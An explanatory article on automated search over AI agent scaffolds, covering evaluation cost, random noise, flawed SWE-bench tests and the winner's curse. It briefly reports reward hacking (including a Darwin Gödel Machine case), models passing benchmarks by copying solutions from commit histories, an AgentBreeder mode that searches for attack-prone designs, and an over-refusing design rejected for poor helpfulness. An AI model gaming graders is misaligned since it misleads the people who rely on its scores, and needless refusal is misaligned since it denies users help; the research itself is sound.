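# Automated search over AI agent designs: how the cost and reliability of evaluation limit it

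## What a search over agent designs does

In automated search over agent designs, a program writes, tests and improves the software that surrounds a language model. The model is a large neural network that, on its own, only continues the text it is given. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which normally stay fixed afterwards. To repair a bug in a software project, the model needs surrounding code that gives it instructions, lets it open files and run commands, stores earlier results, and sets rules for when to try again and when to stop. A model together with this code is an agent. The code, prompts, tools and workflow are the agent design, which much of the literature calls a scaffold or a harness.

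*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changing θ means training the model, which is slow and expensive and affects everything the model does, while changing Σ means editing text and code, which is faster and easy to undo. A search over agent designs holds θ fixed and varies Σ. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the scaffold around a fixed model produced a sixfold difference on the same benchmark.

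Self-Refine is a small example, a hand-written agent design that fits in about thirty lines of Python. The model answers the question, then a second call to the same model criticises the answer. If the critic finds no fault, the program stops. Otherwise the model tries again using the criticism, for up to five rounds. Replacing the critic with a majority vote among five separate answers gives a different agent design with the same model weights.

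### Search space, search algorithm, evaluation function

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gave the field its usual formulation, which has three parts. The search space is the set of designs the search can express. A method that rewrites only prompts can never find a better workflow, whereas one that writes designs in a general programming language can in principle find any design. The search algorithm decides which design to try next. The evaluation function gives each design a numerical score, usually its accuracy on questions with known answers, though the score could also include cost, speed or safety.

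The evaluation function has an older name in evolutionary computing, the fitness function. The grader is the part of the evaluation function that judges a single output. For a sum, it compares the agent's number with the right one; for a programming job, it runs a test suite; for other work, it may be a simulator, another model or a person. A task run is one attempt by one design at one task, with its grade, and a design's score summarises many task runs.

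Hu and colleagues tried the idea out with an algorithm they named Meta Agent Search. GPT-4 served as the meta-agent, the model-driven program that writes or edits candidates, a candidate being any one design that the search produces. A framework of fewer than 100 lines already handled chores such as calling a model, so a new candidate amounted to a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer. One turn of the loop runs like this:

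1. The meta-agent receives the archive, which holds the code and score of every earlier candidate. Before the first turn the archive contains hand-made designs such as Self-Refine.
2. It writes down its reasoning, a name and the code for a new design. Its instructions call for "interestingly new agents". It then reviews its own proposal twice, looking for mistakes and for too close a likeness to what the archive already holds.
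3. The program runs the candidate on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets the error message and revises, up to five times.
4. The candidate goes into the archive with its score, and the next turn begins.

The search ran for 25 turns on small puzzles from ARC, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids, and for 30 turns on each of four question-answering benchmarks. The candidates themselves ran on GPT-3.5, which was cheaper. The best ARC design asks the model for five programs and drops those that fail every example. It gets comments on the rest from model calls that play a human reviewer and three "experts", revises each program three times and uses the best three to produce an answer. Nobody specified that arrangement, and Hu and colleagues trace its parts to candidates from turns 5, 11 and 12, none of which scored especially well when it appeared.

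The gains on held-out questions were uneven. In multilingual school mathematics, the best discovered agent scored 53.4%, against 39.0% for the best hand-made one. In reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8 on a 100-point scale. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for general knowledge (69.6% against 65.9%) and graduate-level science (34.6% against 31.6%), so those two results are weak evidence of improvement. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer these questions, which a better workflow could not supply.

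### An agent that edits its own code

In Meta Agent Search, the program that writes the agents never changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed the division between that program and the agents it writes. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark score instead.

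Their system starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. At each iteration, the program picks a parent agent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed, along with the task's hidden tests, and writes a software ticket proposing one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The child attempts benchmark tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, about half of the children could. The underlying model stays frozen throughout. The method assumes that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at reprogramming itself, which is reasonable when the benchmark consists of programming tasks but doubtful otherwise.

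The choice of parent is the other change. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, the program computes a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and picks parents with probability proportional to w. Take an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children: its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent at 20% with no children gets 0.047 × 1 = 0.047. If the archive held only these two, the weaker one would still be the parent in about one draw out of three. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance.

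Keeping weaker candidates seems to have helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents. The full system ended at 50.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 39.7% for a variant that always branched from the top scorer, 23.0% for one that kept only the latest agent, and 39.0% for one in which the original agent did all the editing. Zhang and colleagues report no spread for these variants, so the two gaps of about ten points are less certain than the 27-point gap.

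After 80 iterations, the system's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark, which has exercises in several programming languages, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system's changes to itself included an editing tool that replaces a chosen passage instead of the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has another model pick the best. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what coding agents can do.

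The design of the search has lasted better. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several successors. One of them, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also made the step that drafts the improvement editable, whereas the original had fixed it by hand. Lee and colleagues dropped the parent-selection rule and let a coding agent browse the code, scores and logs of all earlier candidates. Runs remain short by the standards of evolutionary computing, with about 60 candidates in Lee and colleagues' work and 15 in *HarnessFlow* (2026).

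### Measured score and true value

All of these systems rank candidates by a score that they have measured. *GRAFT* (2026), a genetic search over agent programs, puts the rule in its plainest form: score every candidate on a fixed validation set and return the one with the highest score. Writing S(d) for the measured score of a design d, the search returns

d̂ = the candidate with the largest S(d).

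The people running the search want something else. Lee and colleagues define their goal as the harness with the highest expected reward over the whole distribution of tasks, of which any validation set is only a sample. Even that leaves open whether the reward captures what the users care about. Let V(d) therefore stand for the true value of a design, meaning how well it would serve the true objective, on average, over the tasks it will actually meet. The relation between the two quantities is

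S(d) = V(d) + b(d) + e(d).

The term e(d) is random error from the choice of tasks and the variation in the model's answers between runs. The term b(d) is the grader's systematic error for that design, which remains however many tasks the candidate attempts. A search that picks the highest score S favours designs with high V, but it also favours designs whose scores are raised by e or b, and the score alone is not enough to tell which term raised it.

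In the Polyglot experiment, each candidate was tested on at most 50 tasks during the search, and the score on those tasks rose from 14.0% for the starting agent to 38.0% for the best one. On the full benchmark, the same two agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks, so the gain probably shrank somewhat more on the unfamiliar tasks alone. Some of the shrinkage may be due to the winner's curse: when many candidates are measured noisily, the one with the best score tends to be overrated. The edits may also have contributed, because they drew on failures in the same tasks that were later used for scoring.

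Zhang and colleagues report no equivalent check for SWE-bench, and the 50.0% comes from subsets that the search itself used. They also moved designs between benchmarks, which is a fairer test. The best SWE-bench design scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The Polyglot design scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a small gain over the starting agent's 20.0%. Its gain on Polyglot also shrank with a different model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of o3-mini, it scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent. So the improvement is real, but V depends on the model and the kind of task as well as the design, and measuring one combination gives less information about the others.

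One defence is to use three separate sets of tasks. The meta-agent may learn from results on the search set, the selection set is for ranking candidates, and the final test set is used once, after the search has ended. *AutoRef* (2026), a search over image-generation agents, applies this separation strictly. The meta-agent can read everything about earlier candidates' runs on the training tasks, but validation and test results are stored outside the container it works in.

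Other searches don't keep the sets separate. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same tasks to guide edits and rank agents. Hu and colleagues kept a separate test set, but for ARC they scored every discovered agent on the 60 test puzzles and carried forward the three with the best accuracy. Because they used the test set for selection, the 13.7% they report for the top agent, against 8.0% for the best hand-made design, is probably slightly inflated.

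A search can also produce a good candidate but select a worse one. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) measures this as "selection regret", the gap in test-set performance between the candidate the search chose and the best one it produced. A regret of zero means that the search chose the best candidate it produced, though there may be better designs that it never produced.

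### Cost, chance and the wrong target

Evaluation limits the search in three ways, which need different remedies. The first is cost, because scoring m candidates on n tasks, k times each, takes m × n × k task runs. Meta Agent Search needed 30 × 32 × 5 = 4,800 runs on the science questions, each with a few calls to a cheap model. Most teams could not afford that many runs if each involved an hour of work in a software repository. Running the Darwin Gödel Machine once on SWE-bench cost an estimated $22,000. These costs have led to interest in surrogates, which are cheaper predictors that stand in for the full evaluation.

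Scores also vary by chance. Language models draw their answers partly at random, so the same design can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The ARC search used 20 validation puzzles, so each was worth five percentage points of the score, and many real differences between designs are smaller than that. More task runs reduce the error but add to the evaluation cost just described.

A grader can also reward the wrong thing. A test suite checks only the behaviour its writers thought of, so a program can pass every test and still be a bad repair. Because the search keeps whatever scores well, it tends to find such weaknesses. Grader exploitation, also called reward hacking or objective hacking, means raising the score through a weakness of the grader without serving the true objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a case of it in a side experiment on hallucination. Extra task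 runs do not help, because they only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. A better grader might help, such as a person, or a model whose verdicts someone has compared with an anchor, a fixed set of human or objective labels. But better graders usually cost more per task run, so a team with a fixed budget has to test fewer candidates or accept noisier scores.

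## Deciding whether a task can be scored automatically

A search over agent designs needs a score for every candidate, so a team must first ask whether a program can compute one. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a Google DeepMind system that runs a similar search over algorithms instead of agents. Language models propose changes to a program, and the search builds on the versions that score well. The user supplies a function called `evaluate`, which takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, and AlphaEvolve tries to increase those numbers. Novikov and colleagues apply the system to mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems, because problems there usually permit an automatic metric, and they exclude tasks that need manual experimentation. Google Cloud's setup guide, *Quantify the optimization target*, states that AlphaEvolve cannot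 search on a task if a person must judge each solution by hand.

### What a usable score has to do

A fitness function is usable if it meets five conditions:

- it runs without a person;
- it is cheap enough to run on every candidate;
- it gives the same candidate nearly the same score each time;
- it separates a good candidate from a slightly better one;
- it rises only when the true objective does.

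How much computation each evaluation can use depends on how many candidates the search needs. Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes. At that rate, testing a thousand candidates one after another takes about a week. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals from its models and can spread the work over many machines. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of proposals and needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one processor.

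Google Cloud's guide requires that the same candidate always get the same score. An ordinary algorithm can meet this requirement, but an agent usually can't, because its model answers differently from run to run. *DarwinX* (2026), a search over agent harnesses, points out that methods for evolving programs assume a deterministic signal, which agent benchmarks don't provide. The requirement for agents has to be weaker. A candidate's average score over enough task runs should be close to the same each time it is evaluated.

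How well an evaluation separates similar candidates depends partly on its questions. Before starting their search in *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) ran a plain step-by-step reasoning agent on 1,000 validation questions. They then tested each new candidate on a sample of these questions, half of which that agent had answered correctly and half wrongly. Questions that every candidate gets right, or every candidate gets wrong, cost money to run and don't help identify the better candidate. But accuracy on such a sample no longer estimates accuracy on the benchmark, so the final comparison needs separate questions.

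The condition about the true objective is the hardest to meet. Google Cloud asks that the score rise whenever the solution genuinely improves. A search also needs the converse, because it acts on every rise, earned or not. With the earlier notation, where V is true value, b the grader's systematic error and e random error, the comparison between two designs is

S(d₁) − S(d₂) = [V(d₁) − V(d₂)] + [b(d₁) − b(d₂)] + [e(d₁) − e(d₂)].

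A grader that overrates every design by ten points doesn't change the ranking, because the two b terms cancel. If it overrates only one of two designs by ten points, it can reverse any true difference smaller than ten. Google Cloud's main defence is to treat correctness as a gate, so that a wrong candidate gets a failing score however fast or cheap it is. Without the gate, a sorting program that returned its input unsorted might win on speed.

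| Grader | Example task | Cost and repeatability of the grading | How the score can rise without the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mathematical check | Multiply 4×4 matrices in fewer steps | Often seconds; same verdict every time | Hardly at all, if the check is complete |
| Software tests | Repair a bug in a Python project | Usually minutes; nearly the same verdict | The patch breaks something no test covers |
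| Simulator | Assign jobs to machines in a data centre | Minutes to hours; repeatable with fixed random seeds | The design fits the replayed workload or a flaw in the simulator |
| Fixed-answer benchmark | Solve school mathematics problems | Almost free; same verdict every time | The agent guesses or has memorised the answer |
| Model judge | Decide whether a reply to a dangerous request is safe | One or more model calls; verdicts can vary | The reply suits the judge's habits |
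| Human judgement | Decide whether a research paper is good | Often hours of expert time; experts disagree | Good prose hides a weak result |

Human judgement doesn't work for scoring candidates during the search because a person would have to assess each one. A model judge needs no person, but its verdicts are useful only to the extent that they agree with those of the people it replaces. The other four graders also run unattended, but how well their scores match the true objective varies greatly from task to task.

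### A matrix and a research paper

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The procedure is a list of 48 products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. A program can check the procedure by expanding it and comparing the coefficients with the definition of matrix multiplication, which gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. If they all hold, the procedure works for every pair of 4×4 matrices, and nobody has to trust the system that found it. The number of multiplications is also the quantity mathematicians wanted to reduce.

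Even for this task, the score must be designed to distinguish between candidates. Novikov and colleagues report that nobody had improved on Strassen's algorithm in this setting for 56 years, so a score that only counted multiplications would leave most candidates tied. A search can add a finer measure, such as how often a candidate reaches its lowest count from random starting points. The method has worked well where good checks exist. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

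A research paper has no equivalent check. Even if its claims are true, they may be trivial or already known. Checking them may require repeating the experiments, and their importance may take years to become clear. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) uses the fact that paper writing has no direct benchmark but paper reviewing does, because a reviewing agent's verdicts can be compared with ones people have already recorded. The same holds for writing and grading mathematical proofs. The system therefore evolves evaluators together with the agents they score, and keeps the scoring criterion fixed within each stretch of the search so that candidates can be compared. This gives the writing agent a score, but any errors the evaluator makes will affect that score.

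Google Cloud suggests another route for matters of taste. An expert looks at pairs of outputs and picks the better one in each, and a statistical model learns to predict the choices. In the simplest version, x(a) is a list of measured features of output a, and fitting means finding weights w such that

P(expert prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(x(a) − x(b)))).

The weighted sum w·x(a) then serves as the score. The expert works before the search instead of during it, and the same output always gets the same score. But the score covers only the features somebody thought to measure. The expert's choices also cover only outputs like those in the pairs, and a successful search will probably produce outputs unlike them. The guide still prefers this method to having a language model apply a rubric during the search, which it calls "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack".

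### When the tests are wrong

Searches over coding agents mostly rely on software tests. In SWE-bench, each task pairs a real bug report with tests taken from the fix that human developers merged. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after a repair, while others check that the repair has not broken anything else. The agent sees none of these tests and solves the task only if they all pass. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and released 500 that looked sound as SWE-bench Verified, which the Darwin Gödel Machine used.

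OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the bug report did not specify. For example, one task from the code checker Pylint can be passed only by a patch containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the report did not mention. One task from the algebra package SymPy, for example, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs.

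OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark. But even if every task outside the audit is sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. This minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated for the full set.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the tasks during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem statements from memory. This may distort a search over agent designs even when every candidate uses the same model. A design that happens to make the model recall an old release note would score higher on the tasks with over-specific tests without being better at repairing software.

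OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, a harder benchmark on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026 it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks more closely, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review classed 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Engineers, five to a task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

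Those lax tests matter more to a search than the overly strict ones. A strict test mostly wastes a task because few designs can pass it, but a lax test rewards designs for work they have not done. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was likely to miss lax tests because it looked at tasks where a model failed, and a lax test shows up where models pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

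For a March 2026 study, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, paid four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged and accepted only 68% of them, so their verdicts are far from consistent. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

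Some rejected patches were only untidy, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, as a human contributor would, so the result does not show the most they can do. For a search, it matters more whether the gap is the same for every candidate, and it differed between models. GPT-5's patches were weaker on code quality than those of Anthropic's models. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose sharply, but so did the number of passing patches that maintainers rejected for not working. METR used only one harness, so its data do not show how much the gap varies between agent designs.

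More direct evidence comes from searches over programs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-scored the successive best programs from 30 combinations of search run and programming-contest problem on private tests. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, OpenEvolve's programs gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though their public score had gone up. With only 30 cases across four systems, the percentages are rough, but public scores rose while private scores fell often enough to matter.

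### Properties the score leaves out

A score can also measure one property accurately without measuring another that people care about. Rosser and Foerster built AgentBreeder to study this problem for safety. It can maximise capability alone, maximise capability and safety together, or maximise capability while minimising safety. The last mode exposes designs that are easy to attack. For the safety score, each design answers prompts that try to elicit harmful replies, and a model judges the replies against yes/no questions drawn from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. When the search uses both scores, it groups similar designs and picks parents from each group's Pareto front, meaning the designs that no other design in the group can beat on one score without losing on the other.

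Rosser and Foerster ran the joint search for 20 generations of ten designs on each of three capability benchmarks. They then tested the results on 250 held-out questions per benchmark. For each run, the table compares the most capable design with the safest one.

| Capability benchmark | Most capable design: capability / safety | Safest design: capability / safety | Safest design: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
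| Reading comprehension | 79.0 / 46.4 | 62.0 / 86.0 | 83.6 |
| General knowledge | 85.2 / 54.0 | 84.0 / 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 39.2 / 52.0 | 31.2 / 95.2 | 49.6 |

On general knowledge, choosing a design by capability alone would have given up 30 points of safety for 1.2 points of capability, which is within the capability scores' 4.4-point margin of error. The search that produced these designs rewarded safety throughout, so the comparison shows only the effect of ignoring safety when choosing the final design, not during the search. The seven hand-made designs give some indication of what ignoring it from the start might do. Their safety scores ranged from 18.0 to 40.8, and the least safe was second best at reading comprehension. When Rosser and Foerster directly rewarded unsafe replies, the search found vulnerable designs while also optimising capability.

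The headline result for the joint search is an average safety gain of 79.4% over the best hand-made design, which scored 40.8. That average combines runs with very different results. Safety roughly doubled in two of them, to 86.0 and 84.4. In the science run, the design accepted as best scored 49.2, and its error margin overlaps with that of the hand-made design.

The researchers rejected the science design that scored 95.2 because it answered questions outside its domain with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The two scores used in the search did not reveal this problem, since refusals count as safe and the design's science score was no worse than the plain reasoning agent's. The problem showed up on a third benchmark, for helpfulness, where the design scored 49.6 and the plain agent scored 86.8.

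Google Cloud recommends scoring candidates on no more than three to five properties. With more, almost every candidate is the best at something, and the scores no longer guide the search. Other important properties have to become gates, which are fixed limits that no candidate may cross, and someone has to think of them before the search starts. There is little evidence about which properties drift during a search. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which describes a search over harnesses, notes that agent-safety benchmarks evaluate static agents and rarely study how self-modification affects them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) partly fills this gap by asking six models largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, but those scaffolds are also fixed.

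### Carrying a design over from a scorable task

A team whose task has no automatic score could search on a related task that has one, then use the winning design on its own task. Hu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with the three best agents that Meta Agent Search had found on multilingual school mathematics. On GSM8K, another school mathematics test, the best of the three scored 69.5%, against 43.6% for the best hand-made agent. Outside mathematics, all three beat the best hand-made agent on reading comprehension, scoring 70.4, 70.4 and 71.9. On general knowledge there was no clear gain, and the agent that had done best at mathematics scored below plain step-by-step reasoning.

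The swap between SWE-bench and Polyglot that Zhang and colleagues made with the Darwin Gödel Machine, described earlier, was a test of the same kind. One way to compare all these results is to ask how much of the improvement available from searching on the destination task itself a transferred design achieves:

share kept = (transferred − baseline) / (searched directly − baseline).

| Searched on → used on | Baseline | Transferred | Searched directly | Share kept |
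|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics → reading comprehension | 65.8 | 71.9 | 79.4 | 45% |
| Mathematics → general knowledge | 65.9 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 30%, within error |
| SWE-bench → Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 | 30.7 | 89% |
| Polyglot → SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 | 50.0 | 15% |

The baseline is the best hand-made agent for Hu and colleagues and the starting agent for Zhang and colleagues. The mathematics rows use the best of three transferred agents, which makes their results look slightly better. The last row is weak evidence of any gain, because 4.5 points would be nine tasks on a 200-task subset, the largest that the SWE-bench search used.

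The last two rows probably differ because the tasks require different work. A SWE-bench repair may touch several files in a large project, while a Polyglot exercise mostly means writing one file from scratch. Tools for careful editing developed on SWE-bench also help on Polyglot, but tuning an agent on short exercises does little to produce such tools. If that is right, a team should search on a scorable task at least as demanding as its real task.

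Transfer also depends on how similar the tasks are. In their later work on *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues took agents tuned on paper review and on designing rewards for robots and tested them on grading Olympiad mathematics. The agents scored poorly, but the part of the system that writes improvements did carry over. Given 50 further iterations on the grading task, it produced agents that scored up to 0.630 on the test set, and it did significantly better than an untrained version. Those iterations still required a way to score grading, so this kind of transfer makes a new search more effective but does not remove the need for a fitness function for the new task.

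All these destination tasks have known answers or test suites, which made it possible to tell that the designs had transferred. Even *SelfSearch* (2026), which is presented as a reward-free search, evaluates its final agents on SWE-bench Verified. The results therefore support moving a design from one scorable task to a similar one. They are much weaker evidence for moving a design from bug repair to a task such as writing research papers, where the true objective includes things that no test in the original search measured. To test such a move directly, experts could compare the starting agent's work with the transferred agent's on the same real assignments, without knowing which agent produced which. This would take fairly little effort because it involves only two designs.

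## How many test runs it takes to tell a better agent from a lucky one

The worse of two designs can score higher even when the grader makes no mistakes, because every measured score includes the random error e(d). Chance enters through the model's sampling, the choice of tasks, and the path the search takes.

A model makes its random draws one token, or small piece of text, at a time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of one agent on the same bug report from the web framework Django. The runs shared their first 93 tokens. Then the agent began searching for a particular piece of code in the first run and looking through the source more widely in the second. It put its change in the wrong place and failed in the first run, but solved the task in the second. Both runs used temperature 0, a setting at which the model should always choose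 the most likely token. In practice, rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change a token now and then, so temperature 0 does not make an agent's score repeatable.

The tasks are also a sample. A selection set of 60 bug reports represents all the reports an agent might be given, and a different 60 could be easier or could suit one design better than another. Rerunning the same 60 does not reveal the error from this choice of tasks, because that error is the same on every run.

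A search's path affects its result because each new candidate builds on earlier ones. If a mediocre design gets a lucky score early, the search may spend its next ten turns editing it. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran each search in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* three times from the same starting point. In one setting, the winning agents averaged 72.6 on a reading-comprehension test, with a spread of 7.8 points between repeats. Having only 200 questions on the test would account for an error of about 3 points at most. Three repeats give only a rough idea of the spread, but much of it probably arose because the searches found different agents.

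*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them on later ones. Adding the notes increased the variation between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. Task order also mattered. In the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easy tasks, one note-taking method gained 1.5 points over an agent without notes, a difference within the noise. In shuffled orders it lost 4.5 points. These agents do not search over designs, but early luck affects everything that comes later, as it does in a design search.

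### The standard error, and what repeated runs show

Each task run gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a single run has variance

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent runs add up, so the average of n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If an agent succeeds 40% of the time and is tested once on each of 60 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of its measured success rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. In about one in three such tests, the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than that. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

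Measurements from 2026 show how much an agent's score varies when it repeats a benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 configurations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a total of 60,000 task runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making whole programs faster, reports results for three rounds. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark that reviews the work of coding agents, reports five runs of one configuration.

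| Source | What ran repeatedly | Runs each | Standard deviation (points) | Best minus worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 12 configurations, 500 tasks | 10 | 0.7–1.8 | 2.2–6.0 |
| *Accelerate Bench* | 8 agents | 3 | 0.6–3.9 | 1.0–7.4 |
| *AgentLens* | 1 agent, 32 scenarios | 5 | 0.9 | not given |
| Ye and colleagues, no notes | 1 web agent, 12 groups of 45–466 tasks | 3 | 0.3–2.8 | 0.6–6.7 |
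| Ye and colleagues, with notes | 2 methods, same groups | 3 | 1.0–4.3 | 2.1–10.4 |

In *Accelerate Bench*, the same agents came first, second and last in every round because their average scores were widely spread, from about 12% to 36%. Successive candidates in a search usually score much closer together, and a single lucky run could easily produce a difference of two or three points between them.

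The standard deviations for SWE-bench are smaller than the formula predicts. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks on average, for which the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but its score varied by only 1.5 points between runs. The formula covers the choice of tasks as well as the model's sampling, whereas repeated runs on the same tasks show only the sampling. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of success on task i, then

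p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. For this agent, prediction noise makes up 1.5² / 2.1², or about half, of the total variance. For a stronger agent, which solved 63.5% of the tasks, it makes up about a quarter. Tasks that an agent always or never solves add nothing to prediction noise. In the *AgentLens* repeats, 15 of the 32 scenarios passed every time and one failed every time, so all the variation between repeats came from the other 16.

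### The best of 80 equal candidates

Suppose a search produces 80 candidates, one for each iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, and that none is better than any other. Each succeeds 40% of the time, and the search tests each on 60 tasks. The scores form roughly a bell curve around 40% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The highest of several independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is 0.85 for three draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. The expected top score is therefore

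40 + 2.43 × 6.3 ≈ 55%.

The search would show a gain of 15 points although nothing had improved. This false gain grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. With 1,000 candidates, κ is 3.24 and the expected top score is about 60%.

Decision analysts call the winner's curse the optimizer's curse, a name introduced in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's simplest example, three options have the same true value, and the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The expected shortfall shrinks when the true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. It is 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they lie three apart. These figures come from a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) that replaced smaller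 numbers in the original paper.

The 55% figure assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. Most searches test every candidate on the same tasks, which usually makes the effect smaller. If the 60 tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and no candidate stands out because of it. In the extreme case, all 80 candidates always solve the same 24 tasks and never solve the other 36, so each scores exactly 40%.

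The SWE-bench measurements allow a rough estimate for a more realistic case. If each task is equally hard for all 80 candidates, only prediction noise separates their scores. With prediction noise at a quarter to a half of the variance, the expected top score is between 48% and 51%, so chance alone produces at least eight points of apparent progress. If the designs are equally good overall but have different strengths, the expected top score would be between that range and 55%, since a particular set of tasks can favour one of them.

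### How much of a lead to believe

The winner's score can be corrected if the team knows roughly how much the candidates really differ. Suppose their true quality varies around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and measurement adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a candidate's true quality, given its score S, is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (S − μ).

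The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. With τ = 3 points and σ = 6.3 points, that share is 9 / (9 + 39.7) = 0.18. An observed lead of 15 points over the average candidate therefore implies a true lead of about 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

A team can get σ from the standard error formula or from repeated runs. To estimate τ², it can subtract σ² from the variance of all the candidates' scores. If σ² is 40 and 80 scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, then τ² is about 49 − 40 = 9, and τ is about 3. With few candidates, this estimate of τ² is unreliable and can be negative.

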